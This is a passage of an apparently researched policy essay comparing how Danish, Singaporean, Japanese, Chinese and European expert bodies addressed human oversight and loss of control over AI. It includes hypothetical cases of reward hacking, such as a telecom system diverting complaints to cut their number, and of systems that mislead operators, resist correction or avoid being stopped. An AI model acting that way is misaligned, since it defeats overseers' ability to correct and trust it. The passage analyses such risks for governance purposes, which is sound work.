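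Smuha, writing in her own name, gives the fullest reply. The group adopted its text by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views on the others. Any member could have written a dissenting opinion, and none did. She adds that on the most controversial points, including AGI, members often did not divide according to their backgrounds. On the lack of binding rules, she says that the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, that an expert group has no power to make law, and that nobody had suspended new legislation in the meantime.

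The argument from consensus is limited, because consensus stops a faction from forcing a sentence into a document but, as in the German commission, favours members who want a sentence kept out. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, so an objection was not quite a veto. But with nine months to write two reports, members had good reason to give way. The absence of dissenting opinions also proves little, since Metzinger signed too and the Guidelines say on their first page that members did not necessarily agree with every statement.

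Her point about AGI is more persuasive, and it does not contradict Metzinger. He blamed industry chiefly for the loss of the red lines, which would have restricted products and customers. She was describing the argument over long-term risk, where an investor like Tallinn might be more worried than a professor of ethics. Business members, the largest block, had an obvious interest in softer rules on scoring or identification. None of them sold self-improving machines, so it is harder to see what most of them would have gained by deleting a footnote on the subject, and disbelief is the likelier explanation for that edit.

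Smuha's conclusion shows how a well-informed person could regard the problem as remote. She writes that AI is "nothing more than an application, system or tool", and that people intelligent enough to create it must be intelligent enough to govern it. The second claim does not follow from the first. Engineers often learn to build something before anyone learns to make it safe, and a tool that chooses its own steps towards a goal can fail in ways that simpler tools cannot.

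### The 2019 recommendations and the 2020 assessment list

The group's *Policy and Investment Recommendations*, published in June 2019, went further towards binding rules than the charge of ethics washing would suggest. According to Smuha, the group urged the EU to explore regulation for the critical concerns named in the Guidelines, and asked it to consider compulsory traceability, audits and oversight before release for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

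The proposal formally covered longer-term concerns because they were on the list of critical concerns. But Smuha's examples of protective measures are about surveillance, citizen scoring and making AI systems identify themselves, all of which are specific enough for a legislator to draft a rule on. The April text had left nothing as specific about AGI to turn into law.

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper on AI, a preliminary step towards legislation. Two months later, in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. The EU later passed a binding law, the AI Act, so the Guidelines did not prevent regulation, though some members may have hoped they would.

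Organisations tested the checklist from June to December 2019, and the group published the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020, as its mandate ended. It includes questions about which of the three forms of oversight an organisation uses and whether it has trained the people responsible. The group kept the question about a stop button or another procedure for safely aborting an operation, but included no question about whether the system might learn to avoid being stopped. A company could therefore truthfully answer yes to the stop-button question without having tested for this.

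The list is also a self-assessment for a particular product, so it is an unlikely place to examine a danger that might come from the next generation of systems. The group's other final document applied its recommendations to three areas, which the European Commission lists as the public sector, healthcare, and manufacturing and the "Internet of Things". The four documents the group delivered did not include the regular assessments of long-term concerns promised in April 2019, and the group no longer existed after July 2020.

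## Denmark and Singapore: ethics as a commercial advantage

The European Commission's expert group saw public trust partly as a means of getting AI adopted. The governments of Denmark and Singapore, two small countries that depend heavily on trade, started from this commercial argument. Denmark hoped a reputation for handling data responsibly would win its companies customers. Singapore wanted to become a hub for AI development and thought public trust would help.

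### Denmark's Expert Group on Data Ethics

In March 2018 the Danish government appointed twelve experts and asked them, among other things, whether companies could make responsible data use a competitive advantage. The minister, Brian Mikkelsen, argued in *The Danish Government appoints new expert group on data ethics* (Danish Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs, 2018) that Danish companies had already gained such an advantage from their social and environmental record. Eight of the twelve worked for companies, including the chief executives of the telecoms company TDC and the retailer Matas. The others were the chairman of the engineers' association, Gry Hasselbalch, who also sat on the EU group, and two professors, one of whom, Henrik Christensen, studied robots.

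The Danish Expert Group on Data Ethics' *Data for the Benefit of the People* (November 2018) defines data ethics as taking active steps to protect the "legitimate interests" of people and groups from the misuse of knowledge gained from data. Under this definition, harm requires someone to learn something from data and use it against somebody else. A shop that sells its customers' purchase histories to their insurers is a clear case. A warehouse robot that its operators cannot stop falls outside the definition, because nobody is using knowledge against anyone.

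The group made nine recommendations.

| Recommendation | Who would act |
|---|---|
| An independent Data Ethics Council | The government |
| A data ethics oath | Directors and employees who work with data |
| An online toolbox of guidelines and examples | The council, for companies to use |
| A yearly declaration on data ethics | The largest companies, by law |
| A data ethics seal for products | Business, together with the council |
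| Better public knowledge of data ethics | Schools, researchers, companies and the media |
| International leadership, with a yearly summit and award | The government |
| Funding and contests for new business models | The government |
| A rule to buy only data-ethical digital products | Public bodies |

The oath consists of nine questions that a company promises to discuss, without committing to any particular answers. The questions include how to avoid collecting unnecessary data, how to prevent discrimination, and how to avoid using data to mislead users or create addiction. An online casino could take the oath, discuss addiction in good faith and leave its games unchanged.

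### The declaration and the seal

The group modelled the declaration on an existing rule. Since 2009, about 1,200 of Denmark's largest companies had reported on social responsibility in their annual management reviews, and the group wanted them to report on data ethics too. The Danish parliament agreed in May 2020. Under Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af årsregnskabsloven* (2020), large companies must describe their data ethics policy or explain why they don't have one. *Denmark*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, described this as presumably the world's first law of its kind.

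The law does not prescribe what a policy should contain. The Danish Expert Group on Data Ethics had argued that nobody yet agreed on how a company should handle data responsibly, and that investors, suppliers and other companies would press companies to improve. But they can do that only if the statements are informative. A company could comply by promising never to sell customers' data or by writing only that it takes data ethics very seriously, and an investor would learn almost nothing from the second statement. Coop's *Politik for dataetik* (2025), which the retailer approved in December 2025, takes its definition of data ethics from the Data Ethics Council's mandate.

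The seal took longer. The government presented a prototype in October 2019, after a four-week design project that August and September. The Danish Business Authority's report *Afrapportering fra sprintforløb til udvikling af prototype for ny datamærkningsordning* names the consultancy that ran the project as /KL.7, whose chief executive had sat on the Expert Group. Three business associations then took over the work with 18 million kroner from the Danish Industry Foundation. One of them was the Danish Chamber of Commerce, whose chief executive by then was Brian Mikkelsen, the former minister who had appointed the Expert Group.

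The Danish Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs' *New seal for IT-security and responsible data use is in its way* (2019) cited a consumer study to show that there was a market for the seal. More than 80 per cent of consumers said they would avoid a company they suspected of handling their data irresponsibly, and 65 per cent said a label would influence their choice. These figures show only what people say they would do, and they may act differently when avoiding a company means paying more or going without.

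The organisers expected to launch the seal, now called the D-seal, in the first half of 2020, but it was still new in November 2021, when *Danmarks nye mærkningsordning for it-sikkerhed og ansvarlig dataanvendelse* (Jensen, 2021) presented it to company directors. The Expert Group had wanted a seal to prove that a product met ethical requirements, but by then the D-seal certified companies instead. A shopper who sees it on a doorbell camera's website learns that the manufacturer has good procedures, but not whether that camera sends more footage than it needs to.

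DataEthics.eu's *Danish Labeling Program for Digital Accountability* lists eight criteria for the Danish seal, including IT security, privacy, and reliable algorithms and AI. The data ethics criterion requires a company to put people first and assess the short- and long-term consequences of using data. The seal's secretariat assesses companies and checks them every year, but there is no independent external audit. DataEthics.eu, the think tank that Hasselbalch co-founded, called this "a very good beginning", although one of its own people had helped design three of the criteria. The seal was apparently still in use in April 2026, when the security company SecureFirst described it in *What is the D-mark?* (2026).

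A seal works best when the people at risk are also the customers, as they usually are with privacy. They can take their business elsewhere, so the company has a reason to behave well. A seal works much less well when the danger falls mostly on outsiders, as it might if an AI system escaped its operators' control, because customers have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers.

### Denmark's Data Ethics Council

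The Danish government announced the Data Ethics Council in October 2018, shortly before the Expert Group published its final report. According to Research Professional News, the innovation minister wanted advice on using data responsibly to develop the public sector. The Council's mandate, Finansministeriet's *Kommissorium for Dataetisk Råd* (January 2019), covers companies and public authorities. The Council's two main tasks are to stimulate public debate and to support responsible data use, partly by helping to make it a competitive advantage.

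The mandate defines data ethics as the ethical side of the relationship between technology and citizens' fundamental rights, legal protection and the basic values of society. This definition is much broader than the Expert Group's and would easily cover a system that nobody could stop. The Council is independent of the government and may choose its own subjects within the mandate, which lists AI and machine learning among the new technologies to discuss. But the mandate's examples are more familiar: biased training data, addictive design, insurers' use of new data and robots in customer service.

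Ministers appointed the Council's twelve members. The most important criterion was practical or technical knowledge of how businesses or public authorities use technology, so that the Council could give decision-makers concrete help. The Council was not to interpret the law or rule on individual cases, which was the job of the data protection authority and other regulators. These rules were sensible for a body that advises on current practice, but they gave ministers less reason to appoint someone who studies what AI systems might do in ten years.

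By 2026 the Council had sixteen members and came under the Ministry of the Interior and Health. Nationalt Center for Etik, which provides the Council's secretariat, reports in its *Årsrapport 2025* that the Council met four times in 2025 and also held a retreat and a summer seminar. The centre was preparing to merge with the Danish Health Authority. The Council's four projects in 2025 were on generative AI in the public sector, AI in health and welfare, age verification online, and facial recognition by the police. Its subjects for 2026 are AI in social services cases, digital sovereignty, and ethical tools for health professionals and companies.

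The Council (Dataetisk Råd in Danish) has also become more willing to oppose the government. In June 2025 it objected that ministers had proposed a bill on the domestic intelligence service without assessing the ethical consequences. It did its own assessment, *Dataetisk konsekvensvurdering af lovforslag om Politiets Efterretningstjeneste (PET)* (2025), and found serious problems. It also recommended banning the most intrusive forms of facial recognition by the police. That December it commented on a bill about AI in care for the elderly, and noted in its response, *Høringssvar til høring over udkast til lov om ændring af ældreloven* (2025), that it had not been on the consultation list. The Council's influence is probably limited if it is left off the list for a bill on AI.

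None of the Council's seven subjects for 2025 and 2026 is loss of control. Its project on generative AI dealt with errors, responsibility and transparency, and the recommendations included human quality control. In September 2026 the Council published a guide to algorithmic bias. In Dataetisk Råd's *Algoritmer kan forskelsbehandle* (2026), its chair, Johan Busse, said that the important question was which forms of bias society was willing to live with, since removing one can make another worse. The Council was not forced by its mandate to choose these subjects, and by 2026 it must have known about the debate over controlling AI. It may have judged that other institutions were better placed to deal with loss of control.

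### Singapore's Advisory Council

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) regulates telecommunications and also promotes the digital industry. In June 2018 it announced an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, together with a discussion paper and a research programme. A footnote to IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018) lists fairness, transparency and the ability to explain an AI system's decision under ethics, but does not mention safety.

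V.K. Rajah, a former attorney-general, chaired the eleven-member Advisory Council. IMDA's *Composition of the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI* (2018) names Google, Microsoft and Alibaba among the members, alongside consumer advocates and local companies keen to use AI. The council was to help the government write voluntary standards and codes for industry, and to talk to investors about ethics. IMDA's *Inaugural Meeting of the Advisory Council* lists, as one goal, a review of regulations to create "an AI-conducive business environment".

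Singapore's law also designates IMDA as the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), and IMDA published the Model AI Governance Framework under that name, with the Advisory Council's advice. It released the first edition in January 2019 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where many of the executives Singapore hoped to attract would be. The second edition followed a year later.

In a foreword to PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), the responsible minister gave two examples of how fast AI was progressing: GPT-2, a language model whose writing was hard to tell from a person's, and a robotic hand that had learnt to handle household objects. The guidance was for companies deploying AI on a large scale. PDPC left several subjects to others because they deserved separate study, including the effects of AI on employment and the danger of AI falling into the wrong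 hands. It also excluded catastrophic failures caused by cyberattacks on organisations that depend heavily on AI. Loss of control is not among the listed exclusions.

### Choosing how much a person should be involved

The Framework's most original part is a method for deciding how closely people should oversee an AI system. A company decides what it wants from the system, such as lower costs, and weighs this against the risks. It then defines what would count as harm and rates the harm's probability and severity as high or low in a two-by-two matrix. Finally, it chooses to have a human in the loop, over the loop (the EU group's "on the loop") or out of the loop. The EU group's list had no equivalent of the last category, in which the software acts and nobody can override it.

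PDPC demonstrated the method with an online shop that wants to recommend food automatically. It used a doctor's diagnosis to illustrate a human in the loop, but did not apply the matrix to that example. The table applies the matrix to the diagnosis, using an invented error rate.

| Input | Food recommendation | Medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Recommend products without using staff | Help a doctor with an unfamiliar condition |
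| Harm | The shopper sees food she does not want | The patient gets the wrong treatment |
| Severity | Low, since she decides what to buy | High, since the patient could die |
| Probability | High or low | Low: 2 wrong suggestions in 100 |
| Approach | Human out of the loop | Human in the loop |

PDPC did not need to settle the probability of harm in the shop's case, because the low severity was enough to decide the result. That result depends almost entirely on how the shop defines harm. If the shop considers that a bad recommendation could put a customer with a nut allergy in hospital, the same software belongs in a different box of the matrix. PDPC also recognised that some harms appear only when many people are affected. For example, if enough investors follow the same stock-picking algorithm, the market may become more volatile. But the matrix measures harm to one person or organisation,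 so a company that used it alone could miss these wider harms.

Singapore's matrix handles severe but improbable risks better than the UK Centre's *AI Barometer*, which could rank them at the bottom. The matrix has a separate box for such risks, and a company can decide that severity alone justifies a human in the loop.

How much the doctor helps depends on how many of the software's mistakes she catches. If she catches half, wrong diagnoses fall from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100. If she is tired and accepts every suggestion, they stay at 2 in 100. PDPC wanted the software to give her the factors behind each suggestion and their weights, which should help. But a company can complete the matrix without estimating how often the person will catch an error. PDPC came closest to addressing this in a footnote suggesting that companies consider whether it is feasible or meaningful to involve a person at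 all.

According to the same footnote, keeping a human in the loop would be unworkable in high-speed trading and impractical in driverless cars. A driverless car can kill people, so its severity rating calls for close supervision, but a person is too slow to provide it. PDPC advised companies to ensure that a person could take control of safety-critical systems, or that the systems could shut down safely if human control was impossible.

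Companies used the method. According to Computer Weekly, DBS Bank considered the matrix when it introduced an AI model to detect money laundering, and chose a human-over-the-loop approach.

### When a system leaves its task

Both examples assume that the software keeps to its task and that its mistakes are wrong answers. The error rate of 2 in 100 presumably comes from past cases, so it is useful only if the software keeps behaving as it did then. The shop's low severity rating also assumes that the software can only make recommendations. Suppose the shop later lets it set prices and order stock, with the goal of increasing sales. Shoppers can still refuse a recommendation, but refusing no longer limits the damage. PDPC advised companies to review their ratings regularly, and a review should catch a change that managers made themselves. But a company can only rate harms it has thought of,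 so a review is much less likely to catch an unforeseen method the software finds for increasing sales.

PDPC recommended a human over the loop partly so that someone could take over after "unexpected or undesirable events", such as a failure of the model. Its example was a driver who changes the route on a navigation system because of traffic. The driver can see the road for herself, and the navigation system can't stop her from changing the route. For safety-critical systems, though, PDPC expected the AI system to supply the information a person would need to take control. This safeguard would fail if the system gave misleading information or avoided being stopped. Few companies in Singapore had reason to worry about that in 2020, and the government returned to the subject in its later guidance on AI agents.

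The Danish Expert Group did not discuss systems acting outside their intended task, even as a technical fault. Its report uses "control" to mean people's control over their own data. Denmark and Singapore differed partly because they counted different things as harm. Denmark focused on companies misusing what they knew about people, which requires someone to misuse it, while Singapore focused on the results of decisions about people, and software can make a harmful decision that nobody wanted.

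Both governments relied mainly on companies to act and on customers to reward them for it, although Denmark also legislated for its largest companies. Most of the advice was for companies that used data or AI. A retailer in Copenhagen or a bank in Singapore can decide where to use a model and who should monitor it. But if the model came from a developer abroad and tended to resist correction, the retailer or bank could do little except stop using it.

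## Japan, China and the European Group on Ethics: bodies that named control

Expert groups in Denmark and Singapore wrote mainly for companies that use AI. By July 2017, before either group was appointed, experts advising Japan's communications ministry had drafted guidelines for AI developers. The draft names "loss of control" as a risk and encourages developers to check whether they can shut a system down. China's national expert committee and the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies also wrote about control before 2020. The three bodies meant different things by control, and only the Japanese experts described tests that an engineer could carry out.

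### Japan's principle of controllability

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications approached AI in terms of networks. When Japan hosted the G7's information and communications ministers in April 2016, it proposed principles for AI research and development. The ministry's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* lists eight principles, including safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. In October 2016 the ministry set up an advisory group, the Conference toward AI Network Society. Tsuchiya (2018) told a United Nations forum that the group's tasks included contributing to international guidelines and assessing the risks of "AI networking" in each sector of society.

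AI networking meant connecting AI systems to each other and to other machines over the internet. This framing starts from connected machines rather than automated decisions about people, so it soon raises the question of how to disconnect a machine. If a factory's AI system orders electricity from a supplier whose own AI system sets the price, each system reacts to the other, and neither company can predict the result by examining its own software. The Conference warned developers about unintended events of this kind.

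The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017) defines AI as software that can change its own outputs or programs while in use, for instance by learning. The Conference had mainly narrow AI in mind, but according to a footnote, the definition will also cover artificial general intelligence if it has the same ability. The guidelines could therefore apply to much more capable systems without a prediction of when they would arrive, a question that had occupied the White House the year before.

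The Conference's 34 members included the heads of IBM Japan and Microsoft Japan, senior executives from NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu, a Google policy director, and professors of law, economics, engineering and informatics. The data protection authority's secretariat only observed, whereas two members of Germany's Data Ethics Commission ran such authorities. The Conference raised loss of control even though companies that make AI were well represented, so their presence does not by itself keep the subject out of a document.

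But the Conference also promised those companies that it did not want regulation. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published another Japanese version of the text, apparently an earlier draft. Its statement of purpose refers only to "risks" and calls the guidelines non-binding. In the version that matches the July 2017 text, the ministry's experts gave lack of transparency and loss of control as examples of the risks, and called the guidelines "non-regulatory" as well as non-binding. If the other version did come first, the Conference became more explicit about both the danger and its opposition to regulation in the same round of editing.

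### What a developer was supposed to test

Controllability is the third of the draft's nine principles. The principle states only that developers should "pay attention to the controllability of AI systems", but the attached comment encourages them to assess the risks before release, perhaps by experimenting in a laboratory or a sandbox, a secure environment cut off from the outside world.

The Conference gave two examples of what to look for. One was reward hacking, in which a system formally achieves its goal but not in the way its developer intended. The other was behaviour that emerges as a system learns in use. For reward hacking, it cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the cleaning-robot paper that the White House had also used.

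Suppose a telephone company trains a system to reduce complaints about faults. The system might learn to divert angry customers to a line that nobody answers, because that reduces complaints fastest. In a sandbox with simulated customers, the developer would see complaints fall while the number of faults stayed the same, and could change the goal before the system diverted any real customers.

The Conference also wanted developers to consider whether supervision and countermeasures would be effective. The countermeasures it listed were shutting the system down, disconnecting it from networks and repairing it. But a shutdown may leave copies running elsewhere, disconnecting the telephone company's system might also take down the emergency line, and repair requires someone to understand what went wrong. A developer would learn much more by trying all three in a sandbox than by answering yes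 to the EU expert group's later question about a stop button.

Such tests can still miss rare failures. If a system fails once in every 10,000 runs, 1,000 independent test runs have about a 90 per cent chance of showing no failures. If customers use the system a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. The Conference also accepted that learning may change a system after its release, which makes the earlier results less reliable.

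The comment has other weaknesses. It allows "other trustworthy AI systems" to do the supervising, which is sensible when events move too quickly for people, but doesn't explain how to establish that the supervisor is trustworthy. It recommends effective countermeasures only as far as the characteristics of the technology allow, so a developer whose technique makes a system hard to stop could claim an exception in the case where the principle matters most. The guidelines also don't apply to development in closed laboratories. The Conference wanted to protect academic freedom, and research in a sealed laboratory should usually be safer, but only while the laboratory stays sealed.

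Even so, no other government advisory body in these years gave control as much prominence. The draft limits its safety principle to systems that might cause harm through moving parts or other devices, and its transparency principle to those that might affect people's lives, freedom, privacy or property, but it sets no such limit on controllability. It gives one sentence, under ethics, to discrimination caused by biased data, a central concern of the British and German bodies.

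### Controllability drops out of the headings

The ministry took the draft abroad for discussion at the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). According to Tsuchiya, G7 ministers took up "human centric AI" in Turin in September 2017, and the ministry held a conference with the OECD in Paris that October. The Conference's *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018), which address the people who use AI, start from the same observation that systems may keep changing after release, so developers cannot deal with every problem in advance.

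In 2019 the Japanese government adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which had more political weight than a ministry's draft. The seven principles cover human-centredness, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and fairness together with accountability and transparency. Controllability no longer had its own principle. The document was about preparing society for AI, and its introduction, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, calls for an "AI-Ready Society" and a redesign of Japan's industry, social systems and governance. It still calls for research and safe use, but the 2017 draft would have given a developer more to test.

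The two documents had different purposes, so the change does not prove that officials had stopped worrying about control. But the draft did not become a rule, and Japan created an AI safety institute only years later. The Conference had expected standards bodies to produce recommended models that conformed to its guidelines. In 2023 two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, circulated a draft specification, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, but it is unclear whether the Japanese work influenced it.

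### China's two sets of principles in 2019

China's Ministry of Science and Technology set up its expert committee in March 2019 to research policy on governing AI and find areas for international cooperation. New America's *Translation* (2019) lists seven members: five academics, including the chair, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, and one person each from the retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii. The committee followed from the 2017 national AI plan, which had already made control part of national policy. The plan went far beyond data ethics, covering research, industry, education and the courts. It promised the "safe, reliable and controllable development" of AI, in the words of the Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2023). It also called for models and tools to test the security of AI algorithms,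 according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

On 17 June 2019 the committee published eight principles. Under the fifth, AI systems should become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and people should be able to audit, supervise and trace them. It also calls for tamper resistance and the ability to assess AI security. Under the eighth, people should "continue to research and anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", in the wording of DigiChina's *Translation* (2019). The British, German and Danish bodies made no such general commitment in their main reports.

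Another Chinese document had been more explicit three weeks earlier. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, backed by the science ministry and the city government according to Packt, released fifteen principles on 25 May. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* encourage continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, under the heading "Long-term Planning". Under a separate principle, "Control Risks", developers should keep improving the controllability of their systems to protect data, the system itself and its surroundings. Tsinghua University, Peking University and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed the principles.

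The two documents are not independent evidence of Chinese opinion, because Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the lead drafter of the Beijing principles, also sat on the national committee. The national text is vaguer about which systems it means, but it calls for the research rather than just encouraging it. Neither document assigned the research to an institution, gave it a budget or set a deadline. *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019) reported that experts expected the national principles to guide scientists and lawmakers.

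### What "safe and controllable" can mean

The Chinese phrase *anquan kekong* usually appears in English as "safe and controllable" or "secure and controllable". *Anquan* means both safety and security, so a translator must choose one or, like DigiChina, write "secure/safe". The state-run China Daily chose "Safety and Controllability" as the heading of the fifth principle in its English text of the *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence.

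*Kekong*, "controllable", is harder to interpret because it does not specify who should control what. Chinese officials had used the whole phrase about information technology for years before they applied it to AI. The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017) explains that many of them feared American companies such as Cisco and Microsoft had become too deeply embedded in Chinese networks. Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance made that fear more plausible.

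In September 2014 China put the phrase into rules for banks' technology. Certain hardware and software had to be based on Chinese intellectual property and have a "controllable" supply chain, and suppliers had to deposit their source code with the banking regulator. The United States questioned the rules at the World Trade Organization, and China suspended them in 2015. But China continued its policy of reducing dependence on foreign technology. Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021) describes official calls for Chinese networks that were "independent and controllable".

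"Controllable" can also mean under political control, including control over what people can read or say. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from July 2026, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that "controllability" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The table applies these meanings, and the one used by AI safety researchers, to a hypothetical bank whose chatbot answers customers.

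| Meaning of "controllable" | What an inspector would want to know | What the bank could do about a failure |
|---|---|---|
| National self-reliance | Could a foreign supplier withhold the chips, software or updates? | Buy from a Chinese supplier |
| Cybersecurity | Could an intruder take over the chatbot or steal its data? | Repair the weakness |
| Political control | Could the chatbot produce material that the authorities forbid? | Filter its answers |
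| Human control of the AI system | If it acted against the bank's intentions, could staff correct or stop it? | Use a shutdown method that it has tested |

A chatbot could pass the first three inspections and fail the fourth. It might run on Chinese chips, resist every intrusion and avoid every forbidden subject, yet pursue a goal its operators did not intend and could not change. Depositing its source code would reveal little about how it will act, because a neural network's behaviour depends largely on numbers it has learnt from data.

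By the time the committee published its principles, China had an official way to measure controllability, but it applied to ordinary computer products. The national standard *Information security technology—Controllability evaluation index for security of information technology products* (2018) took effect in April 2019. It provides indicators for rating how "secure and controllable" products such as general-purpose computers are.

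The committee's principles use "controllable" in more than one sense. Their preamble repeats the leadership's slogan that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, judged from its context that this slogan was for years mainly about national security and sovereign control. The fifth principle is more technical. It covers auditing and supervision, which could help people correct a system, and resistance to tampering, which is mostly cybersecurity. Nothing in it favours domestic suppliers, so it would be wrong to read it as a trade measure. It would also be wrong to count every use of "controllable" as a warning about AI that escapes its operators.

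### From Chinese principles to Chinese rules

The committee was clearer in September 2021, when its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* called for AI to remain "always under human control". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* reported that people would have the right to stop an AI system's operation at any time. This is close to the plain meaning of control, although the right is useful only if the system can be stopped. The norms set eighteen requirements for managing, developing, supplying and using AI, as CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* explains, but did not specify how they would be enforced, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*.

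China's first binding rules on AI followed over the next year and dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. They required companies to carry out "safety/security evaluations", using the word *anquan* in a sense that had little to do with the 2021 norm. Sheehan explains that the evaluations were meant to prevent politically sensitive content and violations of citizens' economic and social rights.

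In his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, in nearly the same words as the norm. That month Xue Lan, still the committee's chair, co-wrote a paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. The committee may have helped to bring the idea into policy, but ChatGPT had been released between the norm and the initiative, and Sheehan gives much of the credit to senior Chinese scientists who had begun to speak publicly about catastrophic risks.

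China Daily reported that a 2025 revision of the national AI safety framework added a principle on preventing loss of control, with an addendum on ultimate human control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, took the addition as a sign of growing concern. In July 2026 Xi used *shikong*, the Chinese term for loss of control, in a speech about AI. Arcesati called this his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically, but doubted that it showed concern about AI systems' goals as safety researchers understand the problem. Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, wrote that China still concentrated on AI applications and placed only modest requirements on the underlying models.

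### The European Group on Ethics: only people are autonomous

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies came to the subject of control through philosophy. The group has advised the European Commission since 1991, according to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Its remit is the ethics of science and new technologies in general, so it could begin with machines instead of data. Its fifteen members, chaired by Christiane Woopen, adopted a statement on AI in March 2018, a few months before she joined the German commission.

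The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) puts "autonomous" in quotation marks because the group thought the word wrong for machines. The group defined autonomy, in the ethical sense, as a person's capacity to choose norms and goals to live by. This requires self-awareness and the ability to act for reasons, which the group attributed only to human beings. It concluded that no machine, however advanced, has human dignity or moral responsibility. The group argued that people must therefore stay in control of machines, because someone must be responsible for what machines do and people can properly answer only for what they control.

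The European Group on Ethics borrowed the principle of "meaningful human control", which the campaign organisation Article 36 had developed in the debate on autonomous weapons. Under this principle, people, "and not computers and their algorithms", should ultimately remain in control and so be morally responsible. The group pointed out that the software in such weapons is not very different from civilian software, so it made sense to apply the principle beyond the military.

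The argument gives a good reason why people ought to be in control, but like the German Ethics Council's later argument about machine intention, it does not show that they can be. A lorry whose brakes have failed on a hill has no goals or moral standing, and the driver still cannot stop it. The group's definition might even falsely reassure people who accept it, because a machine that is not "really" autonomous sounds controllable.

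The European Group on Ethics observed that many systems are released unsupervised and may do things their designers did not foresee. It also asked whether people would become "moral 'crumple zones'", put in place just to absorb liability, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Suppose a delivery company has one employee watch 40 driverless vans, any of which may need help without warning. If two need it at once, she can attend to only one, but the company can blame her for both, which makes her formally responsible without giving her meaningful control.

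The group came closest to discussing loss of control in its principle of autonomy. It wanted systems to be transparent and predictable, because otherwise users could not "intervene or terminate them" when they thought this morally necessary. But in the same statement, the group described the most powerful systems as often unintelligible and said it is impossible to understand exactly how AlphaGo beat the human champion at Go. If users need predictability to stop a system, and the most powerful systems are unpredictable, then people should either not use those systems for anything important or find a way to stop them that does not depend on predictability, but the group did not choose between these conclusions.

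It also did not follow up its most striking examples. It mentioned that Google was developing AI that reportedly built AI better and faster than people could, and that the program AlphaZero had gone from no knowledge of chess to world champion level in four hours. The same paragraph then turned to the difficulty of explaining such systems and ended with the biases and errors they may absorb from data.

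The group called on the Commission to start a process leading to a common ethical and legal framework, and to investigate whether new legal instruments were needed. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from the Delft Design for Values Institute, described the group's statement as the cornerstone of the EU's planned guidelines. The institute's scientific director had been the statement's rapporteur. Three months after the statement, the Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group, whose guidelines turned human control into three forms of oversight.

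The statement also demanded that developers strictly test, before release, whether a system was safe for its users and surroundings, could withstand faults and hacking, and was emotionally safe for the people who dealt with it. The group did not ask developers to test whether anyone could switch the system off.

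## How often the documents mentioned loss of control

The few Japanese, Chinese and European texts that named control were hand-picked, so they cannot show whether such mentions were common or rare. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers published five studies that sorted the contents of larger collections of AI ethics documents into topics and recorded which documents covered each one. Fairness, privacy and transparency ranked high in these counts, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) came near the bottom or had no category. None of the studies gives a figure for loss of control itself. The closest topics are "human control", which is broader, and AGI, which is narrower.

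### How the researchers counted

The simplest method was to search for words. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) compared 27 sets of principles this way. Only four came from governments or their advisers: two Japanese drafts, the House of Lords committee's proposed code and the statement by the European Group on Ethics. They chose keywords for ten topics and used software to find words with similar meanings, so that a search for "fairness" also found "unfair". They counted a topic as covered if any of its words appeared even once.

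For *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) read 84 documents and grouped their contents under eleven principles. Government agencies issued 18 of the documents and intergovernmental or supranational bodies issued 8, together 31 per cent of the total. The collection includes the White House, European Parliament and House of Lords reports, the EU expert group's guidelines, the Japanese draft for developers and an early discussion paper from Singapore. It includes nothing from the UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, Denmark's Expert Group, any Chinese body or Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which had not yet reported.

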